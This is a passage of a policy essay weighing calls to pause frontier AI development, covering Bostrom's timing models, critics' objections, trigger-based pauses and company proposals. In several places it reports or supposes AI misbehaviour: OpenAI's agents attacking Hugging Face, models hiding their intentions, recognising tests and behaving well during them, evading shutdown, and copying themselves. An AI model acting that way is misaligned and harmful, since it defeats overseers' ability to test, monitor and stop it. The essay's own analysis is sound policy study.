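| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The date, and separately a justified confidence that the next systems are safe | Catastrophe (loss of control), time makes AI safer, democratic deliberation; delay is cheap |
| PauseAI, 2024 version | Training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Open-ended, possibly permanent | People know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control | Time makes AI safer, if alignment is solvable; democratic control |
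| If Anyone Builds It draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research into better methods and chips | Unlimited | None | Irreversible catastrophe, almost alone |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Open-ended | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Catastrophe, time makes AI safer, democratic consent |
| Civil society call, 2026, as published by Media Rights Agenda | Development, deployment, sale and financing of frontier AI | Open-ended | Five sets of binding safeguards | Democratic control and present harms, with a brief mention of catastrophe |

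None of the five argues that delay is reversible. Their supporters either assume it is or argue that delay does little harm, which is a different claim because even a small harm can be permanent.

### The point of no return

The argument for stopping immediately, as opposed to soon, runs through several of these documents and the statements of AI researchers. It goes like this:

1. A point of no return may come when AI systems take over AI research.
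2. People may not recognise that point before they pass it.
3. A pause that begins too early costs time, but one that begins too late costs everything. So the pause should begin now.

Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains the danger in automated research. AI systems already write software and analyse experiments for the people who build new models. If they could produce the next generation with little human help, each improvement could speed up the next. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* fear that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Signatories such as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic know the research first-hand, though AI companies also have a commercial reason to advertise how powerful their systems are becoming. Leo Gao of OpenAI, another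 signatory, describes a race towards an "intelligence explosion" and writes that going slower would give people much-needed time.

As Business Standard points out, however, the employees called only for the means to slow down, not for a pause. A person can therefore accept that automated research may lead to a point of no return and still reject an immediate halt. Whether a halt is needed now depends on whether anyone could see that point coming.

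Aguirre argued in 2024 that nobody could rely on stopping in time once the danger was clear. He wrote that developers don't know what abilities or dangers the next generation of models will have, and that even the careful companies plan to continue until their experiments are obviously dangerous. He compared this to braking when a car's front wheels are already over a cliff. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which opposes an immediate global pause, gives another reason not to wait for a clear sign of danger. A breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might allow a company to reach human-level general AI after only a few months of training. A government that had waited would have only those months to respond.

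Some warnings have come early enough to act on. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 revealed dangerous behaviour without causing a catastrophe. But the civil society groups write that companies go back to accelerated development after each warning. If they are right, people are ignoring the signs, and better warning systems alone won't solve that. Likewise, in the worked example, the value of waiting depended on the chance of detecting a danger multiplied by the chance that someone acts.

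If people can't recognise the point of no return in advance, they face a similar difficulty when ending a pause, because someone must judge that the next model is safe before anyone has built it. Supporters can answer that research during the pause might produce a better theory of how AI systems work, or tools for inspecting the goals of existing models, and that either could justify a judgement about stronger models. But the less they expect from this research, the more their argument supports a permanent ban.

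Stopping too late can be much worse than stopping too early. In the worked example, a safe system was worth 100, a catastrophe −400, and one period's delay −5. If a pause would eventually lead to a safe system, continuing for one more period before stopping avoids a loss of 5 but risks a loss of 500. Continuing is therefore worse than stopping now if the chance of passing the point of no return in that period is more than 1 percent.

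The size of the possible loss can't explain why a halt should begin now. If the loss is large enough, for example because it includes all future generations, even a one-in-a-million chance of it would be enough to justify stopping, and the same reasoning would have applied in any earlier year. Supporters therefore need some evidence that the chance is unusually high at present, and the approach of automated research is the best they have. The calculation also assumes that the pause will end well. In the worked example, a pause that changed nothing was worse than no pause, so the asymmetry is a reason to start early only if the pause would be useful.

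Developers have been training models beyond GPT-4 for three and a half years, since 2023, and nobody has seen a point of no return go by. If the danger had been a steady 10 percent a year, the chance of getting this far would still have been about 69 percent, so this record is little evidence against that estimate. At 50 percent a year the chance would have been only 9 percent, so the record does count against 2023 estimates that high. Supporters of a pause can reply that the danger grows with each stronger model, which makes the early years a poor guide to the next model.

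### Why six months and forever need different premises

The arguments for a six-month pause and for an indefinite halt both start from the fear of catastrophe, but they depend on different beliefs about time. A six-month pause is worthwhile only if something useful happens during it, such as an agreement between companies, a better safety test or a new law. Its supporters hardly need to argue that delay is reversible, since half a year is a small loss on most views, but they must believe that laboratories or governments can work quickly. That belief became harder to defend when the Institute admitted that its governance measures would take longer, unless the pause was only the first of several.

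The case for an unlimited halt requires a high probability of catastrophe, but it doesn't require believing that time makes AI safer. Its supporters can't argue that delay is reversible, because if the halt never ends, people lose whatever the forbidden systems would have given them. In the worked example, if the risk was below 95 percent, a pause that revealed for certain whether the system was safe was better than never building it. So anyone who wants a halt with no condition for lifting it must think that disaster is nearly certain or that a pause would teach people almost nothing. The MIRI treaty anticipates that the situation will stay unclear, and its preamble refers to the deaths of all people.

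PauseAI and the Statement on Superintelligence fall between these positions, and whether the halt they call for is a pause or a permanent ban depends on whether time makes AI safer. If a halt lasts because alignment is impossible, that would be the right result on PauseAI's view, and nobody would lose anything they could safely have had. The harmful failure is a halt that continues because nobody can prove the systems are safe, even though they would be. In the worked example, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a halt was still justified at up to about a 39 percent chance of such a failure. That limit was far lower when the danger was smaller.

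The same people can support both a six-month pause and an indefinite halt without contradicting themselves. Soares signed the 2023 letter, and Finke cites a paper that Aguirre published that year among proposals never to develop certain levels of AI capability. They may have seen six months as a first step towards a longer halt. But evidence that a short pause would do little harm, or that laboratories could agree on safety rules in half a year, doesn't support an indefinite halt. Nor does a strong argument for never building superintelligence give any reason to resume after six months.

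### Who could tell that a pause should end

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, looked at eight sets of international agreements, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. The MIRI treaty's unlimited duration is therefore normal for arms control, and its drafters point out that such treaties do end. In 2019 the United States left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that had unlimited duration. A treaty on AI differs because most of its supporters expect the world to want the technology eventually.

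Finke suggests judging a condition for lifting a pause partly by its accuracy (whether it is met only when the danger has really fallen) and verifiability (whether everyone can tell that it has been met). Conditions that do better on one generally do worse on the other.

The date in the 2023 letter is the easiest condition to verify, but reaching it would not show that AI is safe. Finke adds that developers who expect a time limit to lapse can spend the pause preparing to accelerate. The letter's other standard, well-founded confidence that the next systems will be safe, does concern safety but is hard to verify, since the signatories named nobody to decide when developers had met it. PauseAI's condition is similar, although its proposed agency would have the authority to decide.

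The conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence could be made testable. Polls can measure public support, and a survey could measure agreement among scientists, if governments decided in advance whom to ask and how large a majority to require. Finke considers having a council of experts judge the scientific condition, but he expects states to resist. They might weigh unemployment against the risk of rogue AI differently from the council, or be more or less cautious, and they would see its power to decide as a loss of sovereignty. He suggests that the council could instead judge whether researchers had solved specific problems agreed on beforehand, similar to the prize problems in mathematics. Everyone could then see whether a problem had been solved, but researchers might solve every problem on the list and still miss a danger that nobody had included.

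Apart from a fixed date, the civil society groups' conditions for ending the moratorium are the easiest to check. An observer can see whether a parliament has made executives liable or whether companies publish their failed tests. However, governments could pass every law on the list with weak standards and end the moratorium without reducing the danger. The exception is the requirement for effective containment and shutdown, which can be met only by showing that those mechanisms work on models that may be trying to evade them.

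Finke recommends a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for going further. He would let a state withdraw on four months' notice if something extraordinary happened, such as a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to match the leaders. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. Under the MIRI treaty, a departing state has to give a year's notice and surrender its chips. Finke worries that states will refuse to sign, or will cheat, if they can't leave when their view of the danger changes. The treaty's drafters are more worried about what a state might build after it left.

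## The case that delay also closes options

Critics of a pause deny that it is reversible. They point out that people who die during a pause will never enjoy what comes after it, and that a pause may leave behind laws and institutions that nobody can remove. If the critics are right, both pausing and continuing close options, and supporters of a pause have to explain why the options lost by pausing matter less.

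### Forty years or fourteen hundred

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching a superintelligence to heart surgery that may kill a patient who will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model allows only two choices, launching a superintelligence immediately or never. Without one, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With one, he supposes, medicine could hold everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that constant risk, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once,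 launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The general version also counts the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. A constant yearly risk of m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so launching now is better than never launching when (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, or

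x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The cut-off depends heavily on how much longer people would live, as these figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The cut-off is also lower for people who care less about the distant future, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to matter much to them. If a year of life is worth 3 percent less for each year it lies in the future, and life gets longer but no better, the cut-off falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

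### What a year of waiting costs

Comparing a launch now with no launch at all leaves out the option of a pause, so Bostrom adds time to the model. If people have a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, about 2.5 percent of them die each year and miss any benefits of a successful launch. Safety research during the delay lowers the risk of the launch.

With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, his figures imply that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is zero when the risk starts at 5 percent, eight months when it starts at 20 percent, and more than nine years when it starts at 50 percent. In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once a dangerous system exists, which favours a short pause late in development.

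A pause that only reveals whether a system is dangerous is worth much less. In the worked example, a safe system was worth 100 and a catastrophe −400. On Bostrom's figures, success gives the average person another 1,360 years of life and a catastrophe takes away 40, so a catastrophe is only about −3 on the same scale. Suppose the risk is 10 percent and a pause would show for certain whether the system was safe. Cancelling a dangerous launch would save 40 years of life per person one time in ten, an average of 4 years. Each year of waiting would take away about 31 years of life per person on average, because some people would die before the launch. The pause would therefore be worthwhile only if it lasted less than seven weeks. For someone who accepts this way of counting, keeping options open is worth very little, and a longer pause is worthwhile only if it makes AI safer.

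Some people also lose more from delay than others. A person with ten years left to live is four times as likely as the average person to die during a year's pause, whereas a healthy 20-year-old can wait much longer. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay.

These deaths count against a pause only if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived sooner and delivered the cures Bostrom expects. He accepts that medicine might improve without superintelligence. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, he writes, 50 years of waiting would carry a smaller risk of death than ten years does now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though that probability could change his conclusion more than most of the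 quantities he models. If narrower AI systems could bring better healthcare, as Aguirre argues, a halt limited to the most general models would also lead to fewer deaths than a halt on all AI research.

### Whose future counts

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal perspective also counts people who might live in later generations. On that view, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents all later lives.

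Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued from an impersonal perspective that very advanced technology could sustain an enormous population across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses a vast number of lives worth living. Even so, he concluded that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should try to make development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible. He estimated that lowering the risk to humanity's survival by a single percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. If civilisation could last for billions of years, such a delay would take up less than one percent of its future.

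Impersonal reasoning doesn't favour waiting forever, because something other than AI may destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom's 2026 paper cites a simple model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the level of the yearly risk from everything else. With a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction from other dangers and a 10 percent risk from AI, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by more than about 0.09 percentage points. The person-affecting model required 2.2 points, more than twenty times as much. People who agree on how fast safety research advances can therefore disagree about a pause because they differ on whose interests count.

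Matthew Barnett, who took part in the same 2023 debate on pausing AI as Ben West, thinks that the impersonal argument for long delays depends on four doubtful assumptions:

- A civilisation that uses twice the resources is twice as good.
- Replacing everyone now alive with other people would be no great moral loss.
- A long delay would not make the eventual civilisation any less valuable.
- Benefits in the far future count as much as benefits today.

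He finds the third especially weak. If human values are so fragile that a slightly misaligned AI would destroy them, he argues, thousands of years of cultural change could destroy them too. He therefore gives substantial weight to people alive today, for whom a long pause would delay cures for ageing and disease and perhaps a great increase in wealth. He is unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but he opposes an indefinite one.

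Barnett's objections weaken the case for a million-year delay more than the case for a two-year delay. Someone who rejects all four assumptions can still think that future generations matter somewhat, and would then need a safety gain of between 0.09 and 2.2 points to justify a year's pause. Critics of Bostrom's paper also point out an awkward implication of the person-affecting view, which is that earlier generations should have risked humanity's survival for even a slim chance of living far longer.

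### Is a 97 percent risk acceptable?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström was shocked that a leading theorist of existential risk had written the paper. He objects that it considers only people alive today and measures their interests mainly by how long and how well they live. He thinks most people would be appalled by the idea that a thousand years of life could justify a 95 percent, or even a 1 percent, chance of the world's destruction. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he thinks the paper's silence about consent suggests an elitist attitude.

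Häggström expects Bostrom to answer that these are only the results of a calculation. He calls that reply a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. The paper includes a disclaimer that its analysis supports no particular policy. Bostrom has also said that the person-affecting view may be one component of a fuller ethical view and that he wouldn't endorse it on its own. He conceded to another critic that people would plausibly quote the paper without its qualifications. On consent, he answers that a patient can make the final decision about surgery and still want someone to work out the odds.

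In one of the paper's footnotes, the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. An online critic builds an objection on this reading, using the example of a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Under the simple model, this launch is exactly as good as a gamble with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, yet almost everyone would find the launch abhorrent. The critic adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble worse, because the launch would leave survivors who could have descendants.

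Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy on the stated assumptions, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the gains are distributed and the possibility that people value each extra century less than the one before. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same.

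This answers the critic's objection to the 97 percent figure, but the objection also applies to the model that includes time. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent and safety research removes 5 percent of what remains each year, the best launch date in that model is about nine years away, when the risk is still 32 percent. Waiting several more decades would make the launch much safer, but many people now alive would die before it. The earlier date comes out best because the model gives no value to anyone born later.

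### Pauses that outlast their purpose

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Many would make a pause wasteful or ineffective, but four would destroy options.

The first is a brief moratorium that becomes a permanent ban, or that governments keep extending without declaring it permanent. Bostrom describes how this could happen even if nobody wanted it. People often weigh immediate dangers much more heavily than distant ones, so each time the launch date arrived they might postpone it again. The people in charge might also always be healthy and middle-aged, so each generation of them would have good reason to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but worries more about it under a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion.

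The record of earlier moratoria is mixed, but Barnett expects an AI pause to continue by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions. If companies had to prove this before resuming, he doubts they could do it within decades. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of legal restrictions, with no fixed end date, that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He considers it fairly implausible that people would never build advanced AI.

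The second danger is that governments create a powerful system of control to enforce the pause and keep it afterward. Barnett argues that enforcement would have to become more intrusive as chips and methods improve. He estimated in 2023 that a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, cost about $1 million, and he expected the price to keep falling. Countries already fail to stop one another from becoming tax havens, and the rewards for breaking an AI pause would be much larger. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades might need a global police state, whose political culture could outlast the pause.

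Other participants in the debate replied that people and governments would rather abandon a pause than submit to that much surveillance. If so, the pause would be ineffective in the long run but reversible. Another participant argued that refusing to build any means of stopping AI also closes an option, because governments could not create one quickly in an emergency. Barnett's argument is strongest against a pause of several decades. A pause of a year or two on a handful of very large data centres would need far less surveillance, although Bostrom's worry that inspectors and agencies would outlast the pause would still apply.

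The third danger is that a pause that came too early and seemed pointless might make people refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Bostrom thinks that unheeded calls for a pause could have the same effect if no catastrophe followed. Events since 2023 don't support this so far. The laboratories ignored the six-month letter and no catastrophe followed, but by 2026 more than a thousand of the industry's employees were asking for the means to slow down.

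Finally, a pause prolongs humanity's exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could help reduce, such as new biological weapons or war. Existing AI models may add to these dangers. If any such danger led to a permanent catastrophe, the pause would have closed every option it was meant to protect.

The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer that uses up its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. A tightly enforced international ban would do more to prevent cheating, but the same enforcement would make it harder to reverse, because development could not continue anywhere if the rules lasted too long.

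### Losing the chance to learn

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe in three ways. It would weaken alignment research, push research underground or into countries with looser rules, and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ended, because chips would have improved during it. The second problem shrinks if all the main developers take part. But Belrose thinks a global pause is very unlikely, and would oppose one anyway, because a world government strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

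Her argument most relevant to option value is that researchers learn to align AI by trying a method, observing how a model behaves and correcting what went wrong. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have limited them to models that she thinks they could already align fairly well. As evidence, she points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and worked mainly on theory, much of which she considers irrelevant or misleading. If she is right, AI safety is a case of Fisher and Hanemann's dependent learning.

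Later events partly support her argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 using abilities that GPT-4 didn't have, so researchers limited to GPT-4 could not have studied that behaviour directly. But the attack also counts against her view that alignment research was keeping up with capability. And not every pause would impose the limit she describes. If new training runs stopped today, researchers could still study models much stronger than GPT-4.

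Belrose also expects that the decision to resume would become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research. Countries in the pause might disagree about when to end it, and progress elsewhere might increase the pressure to end it suddenly. She therefore fears both an abrupt restart and a ban that never ends.

Belrose puts the burden of proof on supporters of a pause, because governments don't pause most new technologies. A reader of Belrose's essay replied that most new technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who thinks AI's risk is significant has already met much of that burden. In another exchange, about whether a national pause could be a stop-gap until stronger international rules existed, Belrose answered that its supporters can't assume those rules will follow, and must ask whether the pause would be worse than nothing if they didn't.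 That is a fair test of any pause that depends on a later agreement, including the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

### Three kinds of cost

Supporters of a pause are right that some costs of delay are recoverable. If a company releases a product a year late or an economy grows more slowly for a while, most people can still get the same benefits later.

Other losses are permanent for individuals. A person who dies during a pause, or spends their last years with a disease that AI would have cured, gets nothing back when it ends. If superintelligence would have ended most deaths, and a six-month pause delayed it by six months, about 30 million people would die who might have lived. Supporters can't call this loss reversible, but they can treat it as one that grows with the length of the pause and weigh it against the safety gained. For someone who counts only people now alive, the loss may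 be enough to reject a pause, as it is in Bostrom's models when the risk from AI is low.

Humanity as a whole could not recover from the remaining harms of delay, which include a permanent ban, a lasting tyranny, and an extinction from some other cause that advanced AI would have prevented. Defenders of the option-value claim must address these harms, because their claim is that humanity can recover from a delay. A pause that humanity could never end would refute that claim, although the deaths of individuals do not.

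A ban is easier to undo than extinction, since later generations could lift it. Supporters can reasonably claim that advantage unless the ban comes with a regime that nobody can remove, or humanity dies out before the ban ends. In the worst case, a permanent ban would lose as much of humanity's future as extinction. In that case, a pause that cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent would be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent was below about 5 percent.

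## The case for stopping later or on a trigger

Someone who accepts that a catastrophe would be irreversible and that a long pause also does permanent damage can conclude that the world should save its pause for when it would do the most good. Development would continue until a dangerous system exists or a test shows that one is close, and then stop. Several limits that AI companies proposed in 2026 follow this pattern, although Amodei rejects pausing and speaks of "pacing" instead.

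### A burst of progress

Bostrom divides the time before the launch of a superintelligence into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until the system is technically ready, and Phase 2 is any deliberate delay after that. During Phase 1, safety researchers can study weaker models and develop theories, but they don't know which methods will produce the system that matters, so they reduce the risk at a moderate rate. Once the system exists, they can examine it directly, run it in confinement and use its own abilities to speed up their research. Bostrom expects progress in Phase 2 to go through four stages:

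- **2a:** very rapid progress for weeks or months, while researchers do what they could not do without the system
- **2b:** fast progress for about a year, once they have dealt with the most obvious problems
- **2c:** progress at roughly the Phase 1 rate for several years, as the remaining problems get harder
- **2d:** very slow progress from then on, mostly through fundamental research

If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, the continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − g). As before, m₀ is the yearly risk of death before a superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch. In Bostrom's simplest model, which counts only the years of life of people now alive, a pause should continue as long as the current risk of catastrophe p satisfies

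p > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

When research slows, r falls and the cut-off rises, so a risk that justified waiting during the burst may no longer justify it afterwards. The table applies this rule to invented rates: research removes 70 percent of the remaining risk per year for three months, then 30 percent per year for a year, 10 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that.

| Risk when the system is ready | Best pause with a burst | Risk at launch | Best pause at a steady 10 percent a year | Risk at launch |
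|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 months | 3.7% | None | 5% |
| 20% | 15 months | 10.4% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 50% | 4.4 years | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |

A burst makes a short pause worthwhile even when the risk is low, and it shortens the best pause by more than half when the risk is high. In his own calculations, Bostrom also discounts the future and assumes that people value each extra year of life a little less than the one before. He finds that the best pause lasts months or a few years for a wide range of starting risks. If decision makers can also choose the speed of Phase 1, hurrying through it is often best, because they reach the productive months sooner and fewer people die in the meantime. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

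The advice to keep the pause short depends on whose lives count. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the same invented rates would justify a pause of about 19 years instead of 15 months for someone who also counts future generations and puts the yearly chance of extinction from other causes at 0.1 percent. The burst is also an assumption, since nobody has yet had such a system to study.

### Stopping when a test says so

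In another model, the system's initial risk is unknown and could be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The test barely distinguishes a system with a 10 percent risk, which passes nine times in ten, from one with a 20 percent risk, which passes eight times in ten. It is much better at exposing a very dangerous system. A single test at the outset would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50 percent to about 20 percent if the system passed and raise it to about 80 percent if it failed.

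In this model, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing tests and continue working on it if it keeps failing, whereas a fixed delay is the same length in both cases. Compared with the best plan without tests, this plan sometimes brings the launch forward and sometimes lowers the risk at launch, and it raises the expected value either way. The improvement is small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. He adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

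The 2023 debate on pausing AI had already produced a practical version of this rule, the conditional pause. One participant proposed that if a model reached a set level of danger in a standard test, its developer should have to stop making it more capable until they could show that the harm would not occur. The test might measure whether an AI system could copy itself and keep running without human help. A pause would begin once the system could complete, say, 80 percent of the necessary steps with 80 percent reliability.

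This participant preferred a conditional pause to an immediate ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 for several reasons. Researchers would have stronger models to study once the pause began. The evidence of danger would be clearer by then, so governments might be willing to keep the pause going for longer. Almost anyone can agree that nobody should build a system known to be very dangerous, and because no model yet meets the condition, companies wouldn't have to give up anything they are already doing.

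The participant conceded that an unconditional ban is easier to explain and harder for companies to game. A trigger might also go off too late, so the participant proposed setting it very low, for example at ten completed tasks from the self-copying test. Another participant thought this would still leave too little time, because countries need years to negotiate a treaty. That participant wanted governments to commit in 2023 to a halt that would start about two years later and last until a treaty was in place.

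### Building the off-switch first

An off-switch for AI development would consist of the tools governments need to stop it quickly, such as a register of large chip clusters, inspectors inside the companies, a legal power to halt a training run, and agreements with other countries. Governments can build these tools without using them. In real options terms, building the switch buys the option to pause, and pausing exercises it. Building it costs money for inspectors and new laws but doesn't delay new medicines. Unlike the case for a pause, the case for building the switch doesn't depend on believing that the danger is close.

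The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* took this position in July 2026, writing that companies, governments and the public "may need the option to buy time" so that safeguards and supervision could catch up with new dangers. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, said people should build the tools for pacing the riskiest capabilities "before we need them". Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the plan works only if it is international and that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the US government got involved.

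Amodei describes Anthropic's earlier lobbying in similar terms. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that safety advocates had mostly supported transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data on jobs because these measures "preserve optionality" while nobody knows what form the dangers will take. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. He proposed that outside experts test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block the deployment of models with unacceptable risks. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft, and says that governments may need stricter measures if AI systems come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

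The AI Futures Project has sketched some controls for pacing, which it defines as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI systems above a stated level of capability. The options include a nine-month lag before a model may assist AI research, a cap on the share of compute that developers may use to make models stronger, and an order to use all compute to serve customers. A government could adopt the mildest first and keep the bluntest for an emergency. The group spent less than a week on these ideas and calls them tentative. It suggests starting with rules inside the United States, partly because if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less valuable methods to steal.

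Barnett's worry about a control system that outlasts its purpose also applies to an off-switch. The inspectors and legal powers would exist even if the switch were never used, and a government could misuse them. But a modest version would supervise a few companies, far from the global police state he fears after decades of prohibition.

### What the companies offered

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) explains why he favours slowing down now and not in 2023. He writes that in 2023 it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models could not then act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He finds today's models far more instructive. He is also alarmed by AI's growing role in its own development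 and by the attack on Hugging Face, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Slowing down might give developers "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous, which he thinks would greatly reduce the risk if they used the time to improve alignment.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives them in full:

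1. Companies assess the risks when they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, as well as before releasing it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. A government body or an approved outside organisation tests and audits models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. Independent evaluators receive access similar to that of employees.
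4. After training a substantially more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The regulator can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

The second and fifth principles include powers to halt a model, which would allow a trigger pause on a single company or model. The wait is a speed limit on every major new model, whether or not anyone has found a danger. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement, and to give researchers time to examine each model before it starts work on the next. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own, as a trial, and said it might lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic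 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published their own proposal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, even if alignment succeeds, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. OpenAI also proposes a series of capability thresholds, each of which companies could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

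The thresholds amount to a pause with a trigger and a condition for lifting it. Altman and Brockman don't say who would decide when a company had met that condition, while Amodei gives the decision to public authorities.

### What a trigger has to achieve

Whether a trigger is better than stopping now depends on how likely it is to work. In the worked example, let x be the chance that a trigger detects a dangerous system, does so before the point of no return, and leads the people in charge to stop. Continuing with a trigger is then worth

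0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × (1 − x) × 400 = 50 + 40x

A pause now is worth 45 + 40d, where d is the chance that research during the pause would reveal the danger, assuming that developers would then cancel the project. The trigger is therefore better if x is greater than d − 0.125. It can be somewhat less reliable than an early pause and still be better, because it avoids a delay when the system is safe.

If detection, timing and obedience each have an independent 80 percent chance of success, x is about 51 percent. Stopping now would then be better only if research on existing models could reveal more than about 64 percent of dangerous systems. If each had a 50 percent chance, x would be 12.5 percent and the threshold would fall to 25 percent.

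### Measuring the danger

OpenAI considers perplexity, used alongside other tests, the most promising basis for shared thresholds, and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". But Zvi noted that GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity score as GPT-4, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could have missed most of the progress between the two models. Perplexity might still detect progress from larger training runs, but a trigger also needs tests of what the finished system can do.

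Capability is only a proxy for danger, and danger may be harder to measure as models improve. OpenAI reports that stronger models have become harder to monitor, so it wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. This is a sensible first condition, because other tests are less informative if nobody can tell what a model is trying to do. The same problem weakens the case for waiting, because more dangerous systems fail more tests in Bostrom's model, but a system that recognised a test and behaved well during it could be both more dangerous and more likely to pass.

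Companies may also have reasons to avoid setting off the trigger. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, addresses this problem for a mandatory wait. During training, developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints. If the wait also held up further training, they would have an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The proposal would therefore let training continue but forbid any internal use of a checkpoint, apart from safety tests, until a set number of days after the developer gave an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights. The wait would start at about 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems appear only over long tasks or when many agents work together. A developer who wrongly claimed that a model was too weak to be covered would pay a penalty.

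The wait avoids some of the measurement problem because regulators need to know only roughly how capable a model is, not how dangerous. But it delays safe models as well as dangerous ones, and when it ends, someone still has to judge the test results.

### Going off in time

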